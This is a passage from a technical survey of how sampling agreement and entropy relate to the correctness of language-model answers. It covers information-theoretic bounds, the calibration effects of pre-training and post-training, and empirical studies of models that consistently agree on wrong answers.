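A model that always picks the option after the correct one, answering B when A is correct and A when D is correct, also has zero output entropy, but it is never right. $H(T \mid Y)$ is still zero, because anyone who knows the rule can work out the correct answer from the model's answer. $H(T \mid Y)$ therefore measures how much uncertainty about the correct answer remains once the model's answer is known, not how often the model is right.

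Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, links entropy to error rates, so it is tempting to use it to get from low entropy to correctness. Suppose someone guesses $T$ from $Y$ by any rule and is wrong with probability $e$. If there are $K$ possible answers, then

$$H(T \mid Y) \le h(e) + e \log_2 (K-1), \qquad h(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e) \log_2 (1-e)$$

The proof counts the information needed to identify the correct answer. Learning whether the guess is wrong supplies at most $h(e)$ bits. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $e$, learning which of the other $K-1$ answers is correct supplies at most $\log_2(K-1)$ more. For the model that always answers A, the left side is 2 bits. With four options, the right side reaches 2 only at $e = 0.75$, so no method that uses only this model's answers can exceed 25 percent accuracy.

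The entropy in Fano's inequality is the uncertainty about the truth given the output, $H(T \mid Y)$. This model's output entropy is zero, so substituting it for $H(T \mid Y)$ would make the inequality hold for every error rate. Even with the right entropy, Fano's inequality only shows that high uncertainty about the truth forces errors. A companion result shows that the best possible guess from $Y$ is wrong with probability at most $H(T \mid Y)/2$. But estimating $H(T \mid Y)$ requires questions with known answers, which the samples alone don't provide.

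### When low entropy does indicate correctness

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that output entropy can be informative under extra conditions. They assume at first that each question has exactly one correct answer. High entropy then limits how often any model can be right. For example, if there are four options and the entropy is at least 1.5 bits, no answer, including the correct one, can have a probability above about 0.65.

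Low entropy needs more help. If the entropy is at most 0.08 bits, some answer has a probability of at least 0.99. If that answer is wrong, the correct answer has a probability $p_T$ of at most 0.01, and the model's loss on the question, $-\ln p_T$, is at least 4.6. A model with a low average loss can't have many such questions. If the average loss is $L$ and a share $q$ of all questions has entropy this low, then

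$$P(\text{top answer wrong} \mid \text{low entropy}) \le \frac{L}{4.6\, q}$$

With $L = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, at most 18 percent of the low-entropy answers are wrong. The model that always answers A has infinite loss on three quarters of the questions, so the bound is useless for it.

This is probably the best formal version of the argument that low entropy signals knowledge. It works because the average loss contains information about correctness, which comes from checking the model against known answers. Without a low average loss on similar questions, low entropy does not guarantee that an answer is correct.

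### What further samples can add

Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the answer distribution $m$, but it can't reveal anything about the truth that $m$ doesn't already contain. With the model and prompt fixed, the particular draws have no further connection to the correct answer once we know $m$. Information theorists write this as a chain, $T \to m \to (Y_1, \dots, Y_n)$, and the data-processing inequality states that information about $T$ can't increase along it:

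$$I(T; Y_1, \dots, Y_n) \le I(T; m)$$

The mutual information $I(T; m) = H(T) - H(T \mid m)$ is the average amount by which learning $m$ reduces uncertainty about $T$.

Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. On every question, the model gives its favoured answer with probability 0.8. The favoured answer is correct 70 percent of the time, whether it is yes or no.

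| Samples | Information about the truth | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 bits | 62% |
| 9 | 0.111 bits | 69% |
| Unlimited | 0.119 bits | 70% |

Knowing the correct answer for certain would take one bit. Nine samples already provide most of the information available from this model, and 0.88 bits would still be missing however many samples we drew. The limit can be much higher for a better model, because the inequality doesn't restrict how much $m$ reveals about the truth.

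The argument applies only when no new information enters between samples. Web searches, program runs, a different prompt or another model can all add information about the truth. A reader who checks the arithmetic in a reasoning trace also gains evidence, but that evidence comes from the checking, not from repeated sampling. *Prompting the Unknown* (2024) applies the same inequality to a different chain, in which a prompt influences the response only through the concept it conveys. It studies the entropy of the response, so its results concern how predictable a response is, not whether it is true.

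### Uncertainty from the question and from the model

Samples can also disagree because a question has several good answers. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the question or from chance, and epistemic when it comes from the model's ignorance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a standard example, a fair coin. No extra training data would let a model predict heads with more than 50 percent accuracy. Tomov and colleagues compare two medical questions. A model should always answer insulin when asked which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks. But it could reasonably name any of several drugs when asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, so varied answers to that question would not be a sign of ignorance.

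An ambiguous question can also go unnoticed when entropy is low. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a model may settle on one reading of an underspecified question and consistently answer that reading. The samples then agree even though the user may have meant something else.

The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, set out, considers many models that are all plausible given the training data. Let $\theta$ stand for one model's parameters, $p_\theta$ for its answer distribution and $\bar{p}$ for the average of these distributions. Then

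$$H(\bar{p}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(p_\theta)\right] + I(Y; \theta)$$

The total uncertainty is the average entropy within each model (the aleatoric part) plus the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model (the epistemic part). The mutual information is high when each model gives one answer a high probability but that answer differs between models. Researchers approximate the mutual information with an ensemble, a few separately trained models.

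| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Average within models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this coin land heads? | yes 0.5, no 0.5 | yes 0.5, no 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Did this obscure battle take place in May? | yes 1, no 0 | yes 0, no 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The averaged answers are the same for both questions, so only a comparison between models can distinguish the coin's randomness from missing knowledge about the date of the battle. Samples from a single model can't provide this comparison, because with only one $\theta$ the average $\bar{p}$ equals $p_\theta$ and the mutual information is zero, however much knowledge the model is missing.

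Tomov and colleagues prove a more general version. They describe the truth as a distribution $p^*$ over acceptable answers, and measure epistemic uncertainty by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $p^*$ and the model's answer distribution $p$. For any $p$ over $K$ possible answers, the divergence is zero if $p^*$ equals $p$. But if the only correct answer is the one with the lowest probability under $p$, that probability is at most $1/K$, so the divergence is at least $\log_2 K$ bits. Any score computed from $p$ alone is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

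An ensemble can also fail, because the mutual information is zero if all its members share a mistake and can be high when nothing is wrong. For example, if each model always recommends a different suitable drug, the mutual information is as large as possible, yet the average distribution may match the truth exactly. Most practitioners also can't afford to train and run several separate copies of a modern language model, as Chen and colleagues point out.

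Tomov and colleagues also tested these measures on questions with several correct answers, estimating $p^*$ by counting how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. Their score is the chance that a method ranks two questions correctly by epistemic uncertainty, so guessing would score 0.5. On TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 across six models, and ensembles of three models 0.85 to 0.87. On MAQA\*, one of their datasets with several answers per question, semantic entropy fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 and the ensembles to about 0.5.

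But the Wikipedia counts are a debatable standard. A model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* could say Elsa 99 percent of the time and Anna otherwise, and it would always be right. Wikipedia mentions Elsa only about twice as often as Anna, however, so the model's epistemic uncertainty by this measure is about 1.3 bits. The experiment is good evidence that entropy doesn't track the mismatch between $p$ and $p^*$, but weaker evidence about whether individual answers are wrong.

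### Iterative prompting

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, by changing the prompt to a single model. Sharma and David (2025) describe the procedure, called iterative prompting, in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*. One samples an answer, appends it to the question and prompts the model again. If epistemic uncertainty is low, the added answer should make no difference, even when the question has several good answers. If the new answer depends strongly on the one in the prompt, epistemic uncertainty is probably high.

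The mutual information between successive answers measures this dependence. Let $Q(y_1, y_2)$ be the probability that the model answers $y_1$ and then $y_2$, and let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the probabilities of each answer taken separately. Then

$$I(Q) = \sum_{y_1, y_2} Q(y_1, y_2) \log_2 \frac{Q(y_1, y_2)}{Q_1(y_1)\, Q_2(y_2)}$$

Suppose a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each. If it still splits evenly when either answer is added to the prompt, $I(Q)$ is zero. If it repeats the added answer 90 percent of the time, $I(Q)$ is 0.53 bits. Samples from the original prompt would have the same distribution in both cases. Iterative prompting therefore doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because responses to the changed prompts provide information about the model that the original answer distribution doesn't contain.

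The method assumes that correct answers are independent of one another: whichever answer appears in the prompt, the right probabilities for the next one stay the same. The true joint distribution is then a product $P_1 P_2$, and the model's divergence from it splits into three parts:

$$\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_1 P_2) = I(Q) + \text{KL}(Q_1 \,\|\, P_1) + \text{KL}(Q_2 \,\|\, P_2)$$

None of the three terms can be negative, so $I(Q)$ is a lower bound on the total divergence. Under the assumption, strong dependence therefore proves that the model's answers depart from the truth. The answers can still be wrong when dependence is weak. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an $I(Q)$ of zero, and its entire error is in the other two terms.

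Sharma and David adapted the method to programming problems, grouping programs that behave in the same way. On easy problems with GPT-3.5, the share of tests passed had a correlation of −0.22 with mutual information and −0.56 with a score based on semantic entropy. They suggest that mutual information did worse because the problems were unambiguous and left little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. But their entropy score omits the weight $p(c \mid x)$ from the entropy formula. In one of their examples, three groups have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, which gives a score of 7.4 even though the entropy is below 0.01 bits. The score depends heavily on the number of groups, so the result isn't a clean comparison of entropy with mutual information.

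A model may also repeat an answer from its prompt for reasons other than ignorance, such as treating it as a hint from the user. Tomov and colleagues consider the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models behave when a prompt conflicts with what they learned in training. Although iterative prompting is meant to handle questions with several correct answers, in their tests it scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA\*, about the same as semantic entropy, compared with 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA.

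## When does the agreement rate match the chance of being right?

The Bayesian case for voting and the entropy case for trusting consistent answers both need a model whose answer probabilities are close to right. At the least, the model should be calibrated, so that when its most probable answer has probability 0.7, that answer is correct 70 percent of the time. Pre-training gives no obvious reason to expect this, because it trains the model to predict the next token of existing text and never checks the total probability of all the responses that mean "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why calibration can arise anyway.

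### Why next-token training can calibrate whole answers

Pre-training lowers the model's average loss, which for each text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Take all the questions on which the modal answer has probability $c$, and suppose it is correct on a share $a$ of them. Now multiply the probability of every response that gives the modal answer by $e^t$, and rescale so that the total is one again. The average loss on these questions changes by

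$$\Delta(t) = \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^t\right) - a\,t.$$

At $t = 0$ the slope of this function is $c - a$, so unless $c$ and $a$ are equal, a small change in $t$ in one direction lowers the loss. With $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the loss is lowest at $e^t = 0.64$, which reduces the confidence to 0.6 and the loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with a separate $t$ for each confidence level, would lower its loss.

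They next argue that a well-trained base model should have no improvements left that it could easily have learned. This is an assumption, and earlier theorems about simpler networks support it only in part.

It remains to ask whether the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the change over the tokens:

$$\pi'(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \propto \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \left(1 + (e^t - 1)\, g_i\right)$$

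Here $g_i$ is the probability that the response will end in the modal answer, given the tokens up to and including $y_i$. Suppose the modal answer is Paris and $e^t = 0.64$. A response that begins with "Paris" has $g_i = 1$, so the model must multiply that token's probability by 0.64. A response that begins with "Rome" has $g_i = 0$, so its factor is 1. A response that begins with "The" could still end in Paris or another answer. It has $g_i = 0.7$, so its factor is 0.75.

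To make these changes, the model must have some internal estimate of its likely answer before it writes the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues say that the model must "know" its own answer distribution, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models may not be calibrated if their developers trained them with a different objective. Chain-of-thought reasoning should break the mechanism on hard problems, because a model that has to work out its answer can't estimate the result in advance.

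### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, among others. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen for their difficulty. For each question, the researchers drew 50 samples at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They then compared the top answer's share of the samples with its accuracy, using a smoothed version of ECE to measure the gap.

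Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The results for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 are typical of the base models.

| Qwen3 model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Instruct, short answer | Instruct, sentence | Instruct, reasoning |
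|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is suspiciously high, because it would mean near-unanimous answers that are almost all wrong. Qwen models sometimes reason even when the prompt asks for a bare answer, and the researchers discarded such responses based on their length, so the short-answer figures for the instruct models may partly reflect this filter. The increase from about 0.02 to about 0.2 when a base model reasons is easier to believe.

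The base models that reasoned were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the others, so an answer with an agreement rate of 0.5 could be almost certain to be right. The original PaLM experiments on self-consistency also used a base model with chain-of-thought prompting, which may help explain why voting improved accuracy so much there. Instruct models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory implies only that calibration may fail in these settings, not in which direction.

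Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition, using five Qwen2.5 base models and GSM8K. They added a small set of weights to each model and trained them to predict the original model's final answers directly from the question. After training, the gap between these predictions and the original model's answers was large for chain-of-thought answers, where calibration was also poor, and mostly small for direct ones. The test needs no answer key, so a developer could use it to guess where agreement rates are trustworthy before labelling any questions. However, fifteen data points from one model family and one dataset are weak evidence for relying on it.

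### What post-training changes

Training on rewards does nothing to keep a model's probabilities calibrated. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is correct 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent, and the model can't distinguish the cases. It gives A with probability $m$ and B with probability $1-m$. Its average next-token loss is $-0.6 \ln m - 0.4 \ln(1-m)$, which is lowest at $m = 0.6$. If training instead gives one point for each correct answer, the expected reward is $0.6m + 0.4(1-m) = 0.4 + 0.2m$, which is highest at $m = 1$. The model trained on rewards should therefore answer A every time, with an agreement rate of 1 and an accuracy of 60 percent.

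Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of the calibration of three Mistral-7B models fits this account. They measured the original model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a third version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The version fine-tuned on examples, which was trained with the same loss as in pre-training, stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version trained on preferences was badly miscalibrated.

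In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. Models further trained on human feedback looked very miscalibrated, though sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. Post-training seems mainly to have concentrated those models' probabilities on fewer answers, and the higher temperature spread them out again. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

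OpenAI's GPT-4 report became a standard reference for the same change, in which a calibrated pre-trained model becomes less calibrated after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) cite it in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* and repeat the comparison on six recent open models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They read the probabilities that each model assigns to the four option letters. Because the models answered without reasoning, these probabilities are the answer distribution, so no sampling is necessary.

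Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but added 0.131 to the expected calibration error (ECE). The chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking, added another 0.027. Together, they raised the ECE from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma 3.

Instruction tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, a 2026 evaluation of 41 models, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on sorting user requests into categories. Calibration got worse in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, instruction tuning roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE). The confidence measure was only approximate, but the result is a good reason to measure a model's calibration instead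 of assuming that post-training harmed it.

Developers now do much of their post-training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed Qwen3-8B through such training and tested it on AIME problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They measured confidence by token probabilities, so this is indirect evidence about agreement rates. Their theorem that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response is also too strong, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. The simpler argument about A and B is enough to explain the drift towards one *answer*.

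### Agreement rates in recent models

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) measured agreement in nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took one response and counted how many of 100 further responses gave the same answer. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset, this share had an ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.268 for the models' own stated confidence. Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.836.

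The agreement rate was much better calibrated on mathematics, where its ECE was 0.037, than on factual questions, where it was 0.144. The theory does not guarantee calibration for models like these, so the mathematics result needs another explanation. The problems may have been easy. If a model's samples nearly always agree and are nearly always right, the ECE is small whatever the mechanism. Stated confidence tends to be high regardless of difficulty, so its lower ECE on mathematics (0.135, against 0.401 on factual questions) is what one would expect if the models got most of the mathematics right.

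The agreement rate matches accuracy much less closely on harder questions. Ding's ECE of 0.41 for GPT-4.1 came from graduate-level science questions. On hard science problems, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that a small Qwen model's most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time in the group with the highest agreement. For a small Llama model the figure was 28.6 percent. This was lower than in its low-agreement group, so even the ranking claim failed for that model. The paper leaves the cause as an open problem. Reasoning may contribute, since Althoubi found that switching on a model's reasoning mode made its wrong answers coincide more often.

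In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the calibration of agreement and stated confidence in large commercial models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral). Agreement had the lower calibration error on the large majority of model and benchmark pairs. They also removed the upward bias in the winning answer's share by using one batch of samples to choose the answer and a fresh batch to measure its share. With two equally likely answers and batches of ten, the share then averages 0.5 instead of 0.62.

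Other tests of frontier models use a kind of confidence other than agreement, so their figures don't carry over to agreement. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the ECE was 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6-sol gave an answer a confidence of 90 to 100 percent (98.5 on average), the answer was right 82.9 percent of the time.

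### Do correct answers resemble the other samples?

Many methods need less than calibration. They need correct responses to have more in common with the other samples than wrong responses do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements that one can test. Each compares two averages of a similarity score between 0 and 1:

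- *Sim-Correct*: a correct response is more similar to the other correct responses than a wrong response is to the correct ones.
- *Sim-Separate*: correct responses are more similar to each other than wrong responses are to each other.
- *Sim-Any*: a correct response is more similar to all the other responses than a wrong response is.

Only Sim-Any is directly useful without an answer key, because computing a response's similarity to all the others doesn't require knowing which are correct.

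To test a statement, Xiao and colleagues compare the similarities for correct responses, with mean $\mu^C$, with those for wrong responses, with mean $\mu^I$. They use a one-sided t-test to check whether the data reject $\mu^C \le \mu^I$ at the 5 percent level. One question often gives too little data, so they also split the dataset at random into groups and report the share of groups that pass the test.

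The experiments covered eight datasets for question answering, summarisation and translating requests into SQL, the database query language. The models included Granite 13B, Llama 3 8B and Code Llama 34B. Each question got 30 responses, five at each of six temperatures. All three statements held on average on every dataset, and the difference was largest for Sim-Correct. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the Sim-Any difference was about 0.22. Sixty percent of the groups passed once each group had five or six questions.

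Each response appears in 29 pairs, so the similarities are not independent, and an ordinary t-test will give significant results too often. The question answering and summarisation results are also partly circular. A response counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, and the similarity score was usually word overlap too, so two responses that resemble the reference will tend to resemble each other. The SQL results avoid this problem because a query counted as correct if it returned the right data.

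As a confidence score, a response's combined similarity to the others had an AUROC of 0.85 on CoQA (questions about a passage), 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on the SQL dataset Spider. Average token probability had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. A competing similarity-based method scored 0.18 on CoQA, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing its scores would give 0.82, so the comparison probably used them with the wrong sign.

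The vote can be wrong on a question even when Sim-Any holds. Let two responses have similarity 1 if their answers match and 0 otherwise. A response's average similarity to many others is the share of responses that give the same answer. Suppose the correct answer has a share of 0.40, one wrong answer has 0.45, and fifteen other wrong answers have 0.01 each. A correct response has an average similarity of 0.40, and a randomly chosen wrong response has an expected average similarity of $(0.45^2 + 15 \times 0.01^2)/0.60 = 0.34$. Sim-Any holds because the rare wrong answers lower the average for wrong responses, but the wrong answer with a share of 0.45 wins the vote.

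### An average over questions

Calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions, 200 of which contain a trap that the user doesn't notice.

| Agreement rate | Ordinary questions right | Trap questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 490 of 500 (98%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| 0.6 | 210 of 300 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

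Over the whole set, the agreement rate is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But it greatly overestimates the chance of being right on the trap questions, where the ECE is 0.35, and slightly underestimates it on the ordinary questions, so the errors cancel in the total.

Suppose a model's answers with an agreement rate of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time overall, but only 50 percent of the time on questions that contain a trap. Both figures are correct averages. Someone who knows only the agreement rate should put the chance that an answer is right at 90 percent, while someone who also sees the trap should put it at 50 percent. Each question belongs to many groups, such as those defined by subject, length or source, and accuracy may differ between them, so calibration over one group doesn't establish the accuracy in the others.

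Nakkiran and colleagues' theory extends to groups of questions, and implies that a model should be calibrated on each of two groups if it can also tell which group a question belongs to. On a trap question with an agreement rate of 0.9, lowering the confidence to 0.5 would reduce the loss by 0.51, over twenty times the reduction in the earlier example, so pre-training strongly tends to make that correction if the model can recognise traps. If trap questions look like ordinary ones to the model, pre-training can't make the correction. The questions most likely to mislead a model are therefore among those where the theory gives the least reason to expect calibration.

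Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The evidence is mixed, since Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration there for large models that could see the answer options.

Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, its unanimous answers can be right less often than their agreement rate implies. Suppose the modal answer has probability 0.95 on half the questions and 0.70 on the rest, and these are also its chances of being right. Ten samples all agree on about 60 percent of the easier questions and 3 percent of the harder ones. The unanimous answers are then right 94 percent of the time, which is lower than the observed agreement rate of 1. More samples would bring the figure closer to 95 percent but not past it. For a single unanimous answer to a question of unknown type from this mixture, 94 percent is a reasonable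 starting estimate, but any relevant detail about the question may change it.

### What labelled questions can fix

If a developer has questions with known answers, the simplest correction is to replace each agreement rate with the accuracy observed at that rate. If answers with an average agreement rate of 0.95 are right 80 percent of the time, the system reports a confidence of 0.80. A common refinement, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases, so higher agreement can't lead to lower confidence.

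Changing the temperature can also help the agreement rate match the chance of being right. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that the usual fixed temperatures give miscalibrated confidence over meanings. Tuning a single temperature improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones, and worked better than more elaborate corrections. Users can't do this with providers that no longer accept a temperature setting.

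Zollo and colleagues looked for a way to do without labels. They draw two responses per question and record only whether the answers match. Each match is like a coin toss whose probability is the agreement rate of the first answer, so results pooled over many questions can teach a program to predict agreement from a single response. Let $C$ be the confidence the program reports, $S$ the true agreement rate, and $Z$ equal 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Then

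$$\left|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\right| \le \left|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\right| + \left|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\right|.$$

More unlabelled questions can reduce the error in predicting agreement, $\left|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\right|$. Measuring the other term, the gap between agreement and correctness, requires an answer key.

A correction learned from labelled answers to one kind of question may not suit another. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions to predict what fraction of its samples would be correct. Its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, programming and story completion, where they were mostly too low. Corrections learned without labels can also fail to transfer. When Zollo and colleagues used matches between answers to correct token probabilities, the average ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069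 on questions from the same source. When they applied a correction learned on one mathematics dataset to another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected probabilities.

Even on the right questions, a correction that depends only on the agreement rate gives every unanimous answer the same confidence. If one unanimous answer in five is wrong, the system will report 0.8 for all of them, which is correct on average but doesn't help a user find the wrong ones. In the example with trap questions, the correction would change nothing because the agreement rate already matches the overall accuracy. To fix this, the developer would have to notice the traps and label them as a separate group.

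Confirming a low error rate also takes many labels. If unanimous answers were wrong 1 percent of the time, 300 of them would all be correct with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. To rule out an error rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, a developer must therefore check about 300 unanimous answers and find every one correct. The developer needs a separate set of 300 for each group of questions that might have a different error rate.

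## How often do models agree on a wrong answer?

A developer who filters out low-agreement answers needs to know what share of the remaining answers are wrong and what share of all wrong answers pass the filter. These two shares can differ greatly.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured both for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 200 questions from each of four finance datasets. They varied the prompt instead of sampling it repeatedly, altering each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each alteration. They scored how well the answers matched from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high consistency.

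| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one, so consistency was good evidence of correctness. But 60 percent of all errors were consistent, because nine tenths of all answers were consistent. In 78 percent of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Keeping only consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 percent. The table counts the same 800 questions many times, with different alterations and test set-ups, so its counts overstate the amount of independent evidence.

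### Harder questions

High agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness when the questions are hard for the model. Ding's participants collected 5,300 sets of 50 samples, or 265,000 samples in all, on 394 questions from the AIME and GPQA Diamond, an especially difficult part of GPQA. The GPQA results follow.

| Model | Sets with agreement of 0.8 or more | Share of those wrong | Majority right, all sets |
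|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 59% | 28% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 48% |

When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 40 to 56). Judging from the table, its answers with less agreement were right about 35 percent of the time. High agreement therefore raised the chance of being right from about 35 to 52 percent, a real difference but not enough to make the answer trustworthy.

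GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but its answers were no more accurate. Ding found something similar in a small check of Anthropic's models, with 10 samples on each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions and was wrong on 36 percent of those, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20 percent of its high-agreement answers. Sonnet was also more accurate overall, but only by two or three questions.

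In the main data, participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with recorded versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82), and both were right 48 percent of the time. A few of the GPQA questions seem ambiguous or seem to have a wrong answer key, which makes the models look worse than they are. The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and don't reason at length unless the prompt asks for it, so the 48 percent is not an estimate for current frontier models.

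### Where the agreement comes from

On a multiple-choice test, a model's samples may agree more on a letter than on the option it labels. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions in two ways and drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was the same option across the orders on only 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56 percent. Both models chose D only about 15 percent of the time, whichever option was there. Mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent, although the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions. Detecting this kind of agreement requires samples from more than one order, but a few from a second order can be enough.

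Samples might also agree on a wrong answer because they depend on one another in some way that the answer distribution doesn't capture. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this on the sets in Ding's data that had a wrong majority answer. For each set, they estimated the answer distribution from the other sets on the same question, simulated independent draws from it, and kept the simulated sets that also had a wrong majority. They then compared the average agreement rates:

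$$\phi = \frac{\text{agreement in the simulated sets}}{\text{agreement in the real sets}}$$

If $\phi$ is 1, the model's fixed preferences among answers account for all the agreement. For the GPT-4.1 family, $\phi$ was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 on the AIME. The researchers also drew new samples from five Qwen and Gemma models, using a single fixed prompt, and $\phi$ was close to 1 for every model on both benchmarks.

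We should expect a value near 1 when the prompt is fixed, because the samples are then independent. The lower values for GPT-4.1 are probably due to the participants' different prompts. Pooling sets from several prompts gives a flatter distribution than each prompt has alone, so the simulation predicts too little agreement. The researchers found that variation between sets could more than explain the AIME gap, but this effect can't be separated from differences between the models using their data. The simplest explanation for a wrong consensus is therefore that the model gives one wrong answer a high probability, though $\phi$ doesn't show why.

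Different models share some of these preferences. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 GPQA questions, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. That is 67 percent, while Ding estimated that they would match 31 percent of the time based only on how often each model picks each letter when it is wrong. The match was 10 out of 14 for Sonnet and 6 out of 12 for Opus, though the Opus result could be chance. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of that excess must come from questions that are hard for any model, because the calculation treats all questions as equally difficult.

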